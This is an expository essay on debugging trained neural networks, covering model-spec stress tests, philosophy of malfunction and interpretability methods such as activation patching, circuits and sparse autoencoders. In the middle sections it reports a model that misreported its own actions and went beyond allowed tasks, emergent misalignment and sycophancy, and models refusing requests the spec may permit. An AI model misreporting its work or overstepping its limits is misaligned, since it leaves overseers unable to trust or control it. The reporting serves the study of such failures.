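In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers took a picture, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat". They altered the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then changed its label to "cat". They did this to a whole collection, most of which would have looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on the altered collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, the new network was right 63% of the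 time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The new network could have learned this only from the tiny alterations, so these must have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs, even though people don't notice them. On this account, a network that relies on such patterns has learned what its training rewarded. It violates the expectation that invisible changes shouldn't matter, but that expectation wasn't in the labels. Relying on the patterns is useful if the network is judged by the labels and a bug if it is judged by robustness, and the experiment can't settle which standard should prevail.

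The result doesn't cover every adversarial example. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed some that contained no such useful patterns, and a network trained on them learned nothing that helped with ordinary pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Wang and colleagues found that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks that learned from pictures without labels, which suggests that the patterns' usefulness depends on the training method as well as the data.

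### Written specifications

Companies that build language models also write down how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out principles, such as assuming that users have good intentions, and illustrates them with examples. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on explained values and judgement than on fixed rules, and Anthropic gives it final authority over how Claude should behave. These documents have what Turner calls correctness jurisdiction, at least in principle. Developers also use such principles in training, often by having a language model grade answers against them.

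Unlike a label, a written principle can apply to a conversation that nobody foresaw, but someone has to interpret it, and principles can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), several of them at Anthropic, looked for such problems in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests in which the two values of a pair conflict, including versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. In one such version, the user wants a paragraph without caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. More than 410,000 of these scenarios remained after filtering.

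Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each scenario. The researchers scored each answer on both of the scenario's values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), using a scale that a language model had written for that scenario. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. For example, scores of 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2 have a standard deviation of about 2.

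The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification that was public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged whether an answer complied. The majority decided, and an answer counted as flagged if it was non-compliant or ambiguous. The results for three samples of 1,000 scenarios were:

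| Sample | No answer flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a finer comparison, the judges flagged all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these cases to the document. If five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research, where a model breaks a safety principle if it answers and the principle of assuming good intentions if it refuses.

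The figures support this only in part. Even where disagreement was greatest, at least one answer passed in about 90% of scenarios, so the document usually permitted some response. The five models come from one company and could share a fault unrelated to the document's wording. The researchers built the scenarios to create conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

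The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence that the wording is unclear. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. By comparison, the programmers in Böhme and colleagues' study mostly agreed on their diagnoses.

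In other cases the Model Spec sets only a minimum. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and the judges passed all five answers. The Model Spec gives no basis for calling a bare refusal a failure, though a user might well see it as one.

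A mismatch can also lead people to question the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that, under the Model Spec, no topic is off limits and models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. They also cite an example in which a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. On that reading, the models are wrong to refuse, but the Model Spec also requires factual accuracy, and the refusals seem consistent with that requirement. OpenAI has to decide whether to change the models or the document.

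### Whether perfectly executed software can malfunction

A network that blocks a doctor's call may have done every multiplication and addition correctly. Philosophers of computing disagree about whether software can malfunction when it executes every operation correctly.

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) distinguishes two ways a manufactured thing can malfunction. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor that has lost some teeth and sometimes fails to start the car. It *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

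Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because all copies contain the same instructions and none can do worse than the others unless the hardware fails. Starter motors, by contrast, wear out one at a time. Suppose a programmer wants x × y but writes x + y. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7. Floridi and colleagues judge the program against the function the programmer wrote, and by that standard 7 is correct. The error is in the design, and the designer is responsible.

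Floridi and colleagues treat side effects in the same way. A 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name as the operating system's start-up instructions, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the update had this fault, so there was no normal copy to compare a bad one with. Floridi and colleagues say software can misfunction only in a loose sense, by comparison with a different program that has the same purpose. If one word processor restarts whenever someone indents text in a right-to-left language and a comparable one doesn't, the first misfunctions as a type.

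Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extends the argument to broken hardware. Suppose an electronic component adds two input voltages, each 0 or 5, and switches on if the total exceeds 7. It computes AND, because both inputs must be on. If damage lowers the threshold to 3, one input is enough, and it computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the component is now defective, but he holds that computing means following the rule embodied in a physical structure, and the component follows its new rule perfectly. He doesn't mind people speaking loosely of miscomputation, but finds the word misleading because a programming error and a damaged part need different diagnoses and repairs. He concedes that miscomputation could exist on a rival theory, in which computers manipulate representations and a state can misrepresent the world.

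Neither account locates an error in the call filter's run, because the filter's weights imply that it will block the surgery. Both would locate any error in the design. For x + y, the design error is a plus sign that a person typed and can replace, but nobody typed the filter's rule about early mornings. The designers chose the architecture, the data and the loss, so the closest thing to a design error may be that they included too few surgeries in the data.

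Floridi and colleagues' comparison between types fits this case better. If training with another seed gives a filter that lets the surgery through and is otherwise as good, the first filter's mistake was avoidable and can be called a misfunction. A mistake that no comparable network could avoid, such as blocking a call that resembles nuisance calls in every recorded respect, would not count. But this method compares whole networks, and it requires someone to have already decided that filters should let surgeries through.

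Parts of a network might also have functions that no designer gave them. Dewhurst discusses the philosopher Chris Tucker's view that what a mechanism is supposed to do is distinct from what it does, and can be set by either a designer's intentions or a history of selection. Training is somewhat like selection because it favours weights that lower the loss, so one could argue that a unit is supposed to do whatever lowered the loss during training. That would provide a standard inside the network, and damage to the weights after training would count as a fault. But a unit that responds to early-morning calls would meet this standard even when it blocks the surgery, because the same response lowered the loss in training.

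### Judging outputs and judging activations

People can often tell that a model's behaviour is wrong even where labels and written principles have gaps. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done in internal tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform without checking first. The testers could recognise both failures by comparing the model's actions with its reports and its instructions.

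They did not need to know what had gone wrong inside the network, and news coverage gives no internal cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause and to train later models with rewards for the correct behaviour. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving the earlier model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the description of the earlier model's behaviour but identifies no cause in its weights or training.

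An engineer looking for such a cause can read every activation in a failing run. Suppose activation 512 in layer 20 is 3.7. Algorithmic debugging would require checking whether that is the intended value, but nobody intended any particular value. The labels, the loss, robustness properties and the Model Spec only concern what the network should do with its inputs.

Even a complete specification of the outputs would not determine what a unit's activation should be. In a network with units like the call filter's, an engineer can double the constant and all the weights that feed into one unit, then halve the weights that later units apply to its activation. The activation rises from 3.7 to 7.4, but every output stays the same. The engineer could also swap the unit with unit 87, along with all their weights, without changing the outputs. Networks that behave identically on every input can therefore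 have different values in the same place, and no test of their behaviour could show which value is right.

Ordinary programs, like networks, can represent intermediate values in more than one way. For example, a shop's software can store prices in pounds or in pence. Programmers find bugs without a full specification of these values, so it might seem that engineers could do the same in a network.

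Programmers succeed because the code helps them judge what its parts should do. In the shop program, someone chose the name `rate`, wrote that function to do one job, and called it where the program needed a discount rate. A programmer can therefore work out from the shop's rule what `rate(80)` should return, even if nobody wrote it down. In Zeller's sorting program, the meaning of `size` was not fully settled, but its name and the surrounding code left only a couple of sensible meanings.

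Activation 512 has no descriptive name, and nobody designed it for a particular purpose. If changing its value from 3.7 improves the answer, the activation is a cause of the failure, but 3.7 was not necessarily an error. The correct value might depend on what thousands of other units compute, and nobody has specified how to divide the computation among them.

The contrast is not absolute, since programmers sometimes have to reconstruct the purpose of variables with names like `tmp2` in code they inherit. Networks also have a few values whose meaning people fixed in advance, such as the inputs and the final score for each token. For the values in between, researchers have to write the descriptions after training, by studying what each part does.

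## How causes are found inside a trained network

Locating a bug requires a system that people can inspect, alter and rerun, and a trained network meets this condition better than most programs. An engineer cannot say what a particular activation should have been, but can set it to another value, run the network again and see whether the answer changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers know exactly how every value in a network depends on the others and can make long series of changes quickly. People looking for causes in most other fields have neither advantage.

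Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* are in much the same position as Zeller's programmers, who could find causes by experiment even where they could not identify errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

### Copying activations from one run to another

A standard experiment in this field is *activation patching*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a language model that completes sentences about landmarks:

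1. *Clean run.* Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. *Corrupted run.* Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. *Patched run.* Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the activations of one component, such as an attention head, with those saved from the clean run. Everything after that component computes as usual from the altered values.
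4. *Measurement.* Compare how strongly the patched run and the corrupted run favour "Paris".

Researchers repeat the last two steps for every component they want to test. If copying one head's activations changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that head carries information that affects it.

A common measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". To compare results across prompts, researchers convert it into a recovery score:

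recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovery is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0), or 0.75, so the copied activations restored three quarters of the preference for "Paris". A component scores 0 if it makes no difference and below 0 if it works against "Paris".

The steps closely resemble those in Zeller's experiments on GCC, but the two methods do not share a history. Zhang and Nanda trace activation patching to *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

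| | Swapping state in GCC | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| The two runs | A file that crashes the compiler and one that does not | Two prompts with different answers |
| What the experimenter copies | The values of variables | The activations of a component |
| Where the copy can happen | Where both runs have reached the same point | At any component, if the prompts have equally many tokens |
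| Result of a test | Pass, fail or unresolved | A score |
| Search | Groups of differences, narrowed step by step | Usually one component at a time |

Matching two states is easier in a network than in a conventional program because every run passes through the same layers in the same order, but impossible mixtures of states are harder to detect. When Zeller gave GCC an impossible mixture of values, it often stopped with an error message, so he could discard the test. A network produces scores for any mixture, including one that no real prompt would cause. Like Sumner and Zhang's mixed runs, a patched run may do something that neither original run did.

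The landmark example also has no failing run, since the Colosseum is in Rome. The experiment finds what inside the network carries the difference between two inputs. To find the cause of a wrong answer, a researcher could compare the blocked call from the surgery with a nearly identical call that the filter let through.

### A circuit for completing sentences

Researchers have also used such experiments to work out how several components produce a behaviour together. The best-known early case is a *circuit* that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 117 million weights, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of these sentences right, according to *Reading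 Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, *duplicate-token heads* at the second "John" attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred twice. *S-inhibition heads* use this signal to suppress the repeated name, which is the subject of the sentence. *Name-mover heads* at the last word then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also contains *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the right answer.

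Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit behaved like the whole network on this task (faithfulness), included all the heads that the network used (completeness), and left out irrelevant ones (minimality). The tests supported their explanation but revealed gaps in it. To their knowledge, the study was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from beginning to end.

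### How the experimenter's choices affect the result

The outcome of activation patching depends partly on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. One way is to swap a word for a similar one, for example by changing the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Another is to add large random numbers to the list of numbers that represents the word. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 500 sentences and checked which of the main heads in the circuit each one found. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the measure, the results were:

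| Type of head | Heads to find | Found by swapping the name | Found by adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads (which also detect repetition) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but the two sets differed. Both methods missed most of the name movers, which write the answer to the output. When the researchers corrupted the first "John" and the "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers. Zhang and Nanda suggest that changing different words traces different information through the network. Similarly, in Zeller's sorting program, the choice of passing run affected which variables could appear as causes.

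Noise may also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the missing information. In clean runs, the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. After a swap, they attended to the other name in the same way. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 0.49 of the lost preference for the right name after noise, compared with 1.04 after a swap. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping words wherever possible.

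The choice of measure can also cause a component to be missed. After a swap, the average probability of the original right answer was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that on average. A head needed an effect below about −0.027 to count as found, and one of the negative name movers was missed because it scored −0.022. Both negative name movers were found when the measure was the difference between the two names' logits.

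The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that play no part in choosing between the names. If a head adds 2 to the score of every name, the probability of "Mary" may rise, but the difference between "Mary" and "John" stays the same.

Copying several layers at once can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. On factual prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower, Zhang and Nanda copied groups of three, five and ten neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. The highest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from copying the same layers separately. Earlier researchers had combined such groups with noise to locate facts before editing them.

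### Components that take over

One way to estimate how much a component matters is to remove it. McGrath and colleagues did this in a version of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge. To remove (or *ablate*) a layer's contribution, they replaced its output with the same layer's output on an unrelated prompt.

Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much its output directly added to the logit of the network's chosen token, and how far that logit fell when they removed the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers might also depend on the missing output. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller.

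Later layers were making up for the loss. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues call this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Part of the recovery came from some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading token's score. They lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that token was missing. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

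If a layer adds 4.0 to the right answer's score and later layers compensate for 70% of that when the layer is removed, the score drops by only 1.2. A researcher who looked only at that drop would greatly underestimate what the layer contributed in the original run.

Programs with backups present the same difficulty. Suppose a shop's software reads its prices from one database and switches to a second if the first is unavailable. If both contain the same wrong price, disconnecting either one leaves the failure in place, so neither is a failure cause on its own, even though the first supplied the price. An engineer would have to disconnect or correct both databases to find the cause. Similarly, a researcher who removes one attention head at a time may find no cause for a wrong answer that several heads support.

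Researchers do not know why networks compensate in this way. Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that the cause was *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. But the Chinchilla model's developers did not use dropout, so it cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally damage parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope with it.

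Layers also counteract one another in an intact network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers' additions averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

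Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer producing candidate features and the next removing those that do not fit. If they are right, an activation that seems wrong for the context may be a candidate that the next layer normally removes, much as a program may hold a temporary value that a later line is meant to replace. A researcher who found such an activation could easily mistake it for an infection. GPT-2, the network in which researchers worked out many of these methods, is unusual because it is one of the two families without this pattern.

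### How localisation methods score

Methods were hard to compare when each team chose its own prompts and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and others released in 2025, standardises the tasks, corrupted prompts and scoring. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used the benchmark.

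To test a proposed circuit, the benchmark leaves the circuit's activations alone and overwrites everything outside it with activations from a corrupted prompt. It then computes the circuit's *faithfulness*, which has the same form as the recovery score:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole network − nothing)

Each term is the preference for the right answer when only that part of the network keeps its original activations. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole network does. The benchmark repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, and measures the area between the resulting curve and a line at 1. A perfect method would score 0. These are some of the results:

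| How the method chooses connections | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Estimated effect of patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same estimate, averaged over several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
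| Competition entry: keep connections with a consistent effect | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Competition entry: score whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 | – | – |

The estimates in the second and third rows use gradients, which avoids running the network again for every connection. On simple tasks, these methods and the competition entries find small circuits that account for nearly all of the preference for the right answer. They do less well on the science questions, and two of the entries did badly on tasks where simpler methods did well. Teams also left many combinations of task and model untested.

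A second score in the benchmark is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer. On the GPT-2 small task, an entry that combined four methods scored 2.43, meaning that its circuits favoured the right answer more strongly, on average, than the whole network did, because they omitted parts that work against that answer. Such a circuit would be of little use for debugging the network, since the omitted parts might cause its mistakes. Arad and colleagues suggest the first score when the aim is to explain everything a network does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. Different methods came first on the two scores.

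The competition's other track is closer to a programmer's search for a variable. Researchers propose an intermediate value that the network might compute, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 15 and 27, and use a method to look for where the network stores it. To test the result, they copy the supposed carry into a run on 12 + 23. If the location is right, the answer should change from 35 to 45. In the best results at any layer, the answer changed as expected in 65% of tests on Llama-3.1 and 44% on the smaller Gemma-2.

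The competition entries, which used more flexible formulas to look for the stored value, did better than the standard method at locating facts about cities, such as a city's country. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible formulas can find almost any variable, even one the network does not compute, and ask for further checks that the variables are real.

Even a high score does not show that a circuit is solely responsible for a behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that if removing a circuit changes the network's behaviour on the tested prompts, the experiment shows only the effect of that removal on those prompts. It does not rule out other circuits that would explain the results equally well, or show that the removed circuit matters for other prompts.

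### Whether a component is the source or passes something on

A head may score highly in activation patching only because it passes on what earlier components computed. In the shop program, `discount` likewise passed on an error from `rate`, and the programmer found this by comparing both results with the intended ones. Activations have no intended values to compare against, so *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment that changes weights instead.

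Researchers compare a base model with a version that its developers trained further to follow instructions. The two models have the same architecture and receive the same prompt, such as one asking for an answer entirely in capital letters. The researchers copy the weights of one component from the instruction-following model into the base model and run it again. If the base model's internal state moves towards that of the instruction-following model, the copied weights contribute something that the base model lacked.

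To measure this, Sun and colleagues first compute the average difference in the instruction-following model's activations between prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it. They then check how closely the base model's activations point in the direction of that difference. The score is scaled like the recovery score, with 0 for the unchanged base model and 1 for the instruction-following model.

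For the capital-letters task, weight patching and activation patching identified largely different components. Activation patching ranked middle-layer attention heads and some nearby feed-forward units highly, while weight patching picked out mainly feed-forward units in early layers. Removing a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Copying the early units' weights restored much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early units are likely sources of the behaviour and that the heads gather and route what the units produce.

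They also traced which early units supplied the 20 highest-ranked heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap between these units and those found by weight patching averaged 35% over six tasks, and was 54% for the best-matching head. This supports the proposed division of labour, but a large part of each group has no match in the other.

The distinction between activations and weights is similar to the one between an infected state and defective code. Activations correspond to the state, and weights are closer to code because they determine what a component does with its input.

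But weight patching does not identify defects. Sun and colleagues studied a behaviour that people wanted, so there was nothing to repair. If the two networks differed in an unwanted behaviour, the method could show which weights help to produce it, but not what those weights should have been. Like bisection, it also needs a second version that behaves differently, so if both networks block calls from surgeries, copying weights between them will not show why.

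What counts as the "source" also depends on the size of the parts that researchers copy, which in this study were whole attention heads and single feed-forward units. Removing a fairly small group of early units could make the behaviour collapse suddenly, although no single unit accounted for it. Sun and colleagues studied only the six tasks for which they could find a reliable direction in the activations.

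Testing every feed-forward unit separately took about 25 hours for the model with 3 billion weights and 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient-based estimate took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger. It agreed with the full experiment on 80% of the 1,000 highest-ranked units in the smaller model, but on only 49% in the larger.

### Tracing bad answers to features

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from answers that a language model should not have given, so their work at OpenAI is closer to ordinary debugging than the experiments on landmarks and names are. They first took a model that, after further training on inaccurate health information, had begun to give harmful answers on other subjects too. Its output was partly random, so the same prompt could produce a good answer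 or a bad one. They collected 35 pairs, each with one good and one bad answer to the same prompt.

The network's activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, so the researchers looked for features in them that made the bad answer more probable than the good one. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, typically about two million in the researchers' autoencoders.

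Removing each feature in turn would require too many runs, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate the effect from the gradient:

attribution ≈ −(slope of the loss) × (activation − average activation)

The loss here is low if the network assigns the given answer a high probability. Suppose raising a feature's activation by 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so the slope is −0.5. If the activation is 3 and its average over many prompts is 1, the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Setting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1, making the answer roughly 2.7 times less probable. The researchers subtract the attribution for the good answer from the attribution for the bad one. The estimate is poor if the slope changes a lot between the actual and average activations.

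They then tested the 100 features with the largest differences by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the activations or subtracting it as the network generates text. GPT-5 graded the answers, serving as the test oracle. Many of the features made the faulty model behave better when subtracted, or a healthy model behave worse when added. These effects were less common among the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models, so, as with programs, a large difference between a faulty and a healthy system may be harmless.

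In a second case, a model sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Using 148 pairs of answers, the method ranked the same feature first as it had in the health case. Adding this feature to a model that behaved normally increased harmful answers by 53% in one test and unwanted endorsements by 40% in the other. The researchers called the feature "provocative" because it is most active on heated political writing and makes words such as "outrage" and "screaming" more likely.

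Steering can also remove a failure without reversing what produced it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that had become less active in misaligned models. Adding some of them back restored good answers, but subtracting many of those features from the original model did little to make it misbehave. In Zeller's example, the line of code that corrected the balance of account 123 likewise left the defect in place.

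The provocative feature is a cause of the bad answers, but its presence in the network is not necessarily an error. A model writing a villain's speech for a play may need it. The developers also know that the first fault came from training the model on false health information. To call the feature's activation wrong in a particular answer, they would need to know what the feature does and when the network should use it.

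## Whether descriptions of a network's parts can serve as a specification

A programmer can tell whether a variable's value is wrong because they know what the variable is for. Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe what the parts of a trained network do. If researchers could describe every part, an engineer might be able to judge activations in the same way, checking a failing run part by part until they reached the first wrong value.

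### A compiled program without source code

Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program. Someone who has only the machine code can often work out what a program does, but has to manage without the names and comments in the source code. Olah, one of the first researchers in the field, draws these parallels:

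| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Machine code | Weights |
| The processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| A variable | A unit, or a feature |

Olah considers the last row the most important. A line such as `y = x + 5` means little to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. A reverse engineer has to decide how to divide the memory into variables and work out from the rest of the program what each one stands for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so researchers can interpret it only if they know what both activations represent.

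Single units often make poor variables. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several, often unrelated concepts (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). Researchers therefore look for features that correspond to particular combinations of many units, called directions in the activations. Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counted as a feature, "car" would be one, but so would an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat".

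In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah notes that training turns an objective directly into weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone reverse engineering a network therefore has no original to recover, whereas a compiled program was built from source code that a programmer wrote.

However, recovering the source code would not be enough to find a bug. A reverse engineer could recover the condition `s > 80` from the shop program's machine code. This would accurately describe the program, including its defect. They would still need to know that the shop intends to give the larger discount on orders of exactly 80 to recognise the defect.

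### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, as in OpenAI's study of bad answers. The autoencoder takes a list x of activations from one place in the network, computes a longer list f of feature activations, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E, D, b and c are the autoencoder's own weights, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. A common loss for training it is

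loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 5, and two of the learned directions are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Feature activations of 3 and 2 reproduce the units' activations exactly, because 3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 5).

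This loss has no term for what a feature means. Researchers name a feature, for example "sports", after looking at the texts on which it is most active. The name is therefore a hypothesis about something that already exists, whereas a variable's name is evidence of what the programmer intended, because the programmer chose it before using the variable.

### Testing a description by swapping values

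*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to test whether a simple program explains a network's answers. Researchers write the program and match each of its variables with a place in the network. They then check by experiment whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. If it does for every variable, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

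Their example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed program computes a + b first and then adds c. Researchers suspect that a particular group of activations holds a + b, and they test this as follows:

1. Run the program on 1, 2, 3. The value of a + b is 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6. The value of a + b is 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace a + b with 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
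4. Make the same swap in the network, by copying the chosen activations from its run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 2, 3. If the network also answers 12, the description passes this test.

The fourth step is activation patching, with the program used to predict the result. If the activations held only a, the network would answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the description would fail. But if they held b + c, the network would answer 1 + 11 = 12, the same answer as for a + b. Activations from a run on 4, 5, 7 would distinguish the two, because the network would answer 12 if they held a + b and 13 if they held b + c. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the program and the network to agree for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs.

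Researchers usually measure partial agreement instead. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly for all four combinations. The proposed program has two intermediate variables, and researchers can test each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, making 32 swaps. The outputs differ after six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%, which shows that the network does not compute its correct answers in quite the way the program does.

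Perfect agreement is unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, according to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Geiger and colleagues tested their method on networks that judge how two sentences relate, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The labels came from a known algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. A network based on BERT was right about 88% of the time and its internal steps partly matched the algorithm, while a simpler network was right 46% of the time and its steps did not match.

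Even here, where researchers had an exact program for computing the right answers, a network that computed them differently would have been just as correct.

### Descriptions that fit any network

The result of a swap also depends on how researchers read a variable from the activations. A variable may be spread over many units, so they first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activations into new values. They swap some of these values and convert the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

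Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm if the map can be any reversible formula, under assumptions they consider reasonable. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can in effect compute the algorithm itself.

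Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested untrained language models, with random weights, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, although these models have no method for finding the indirect object. They also found maps for very small trained models that could not do the task.

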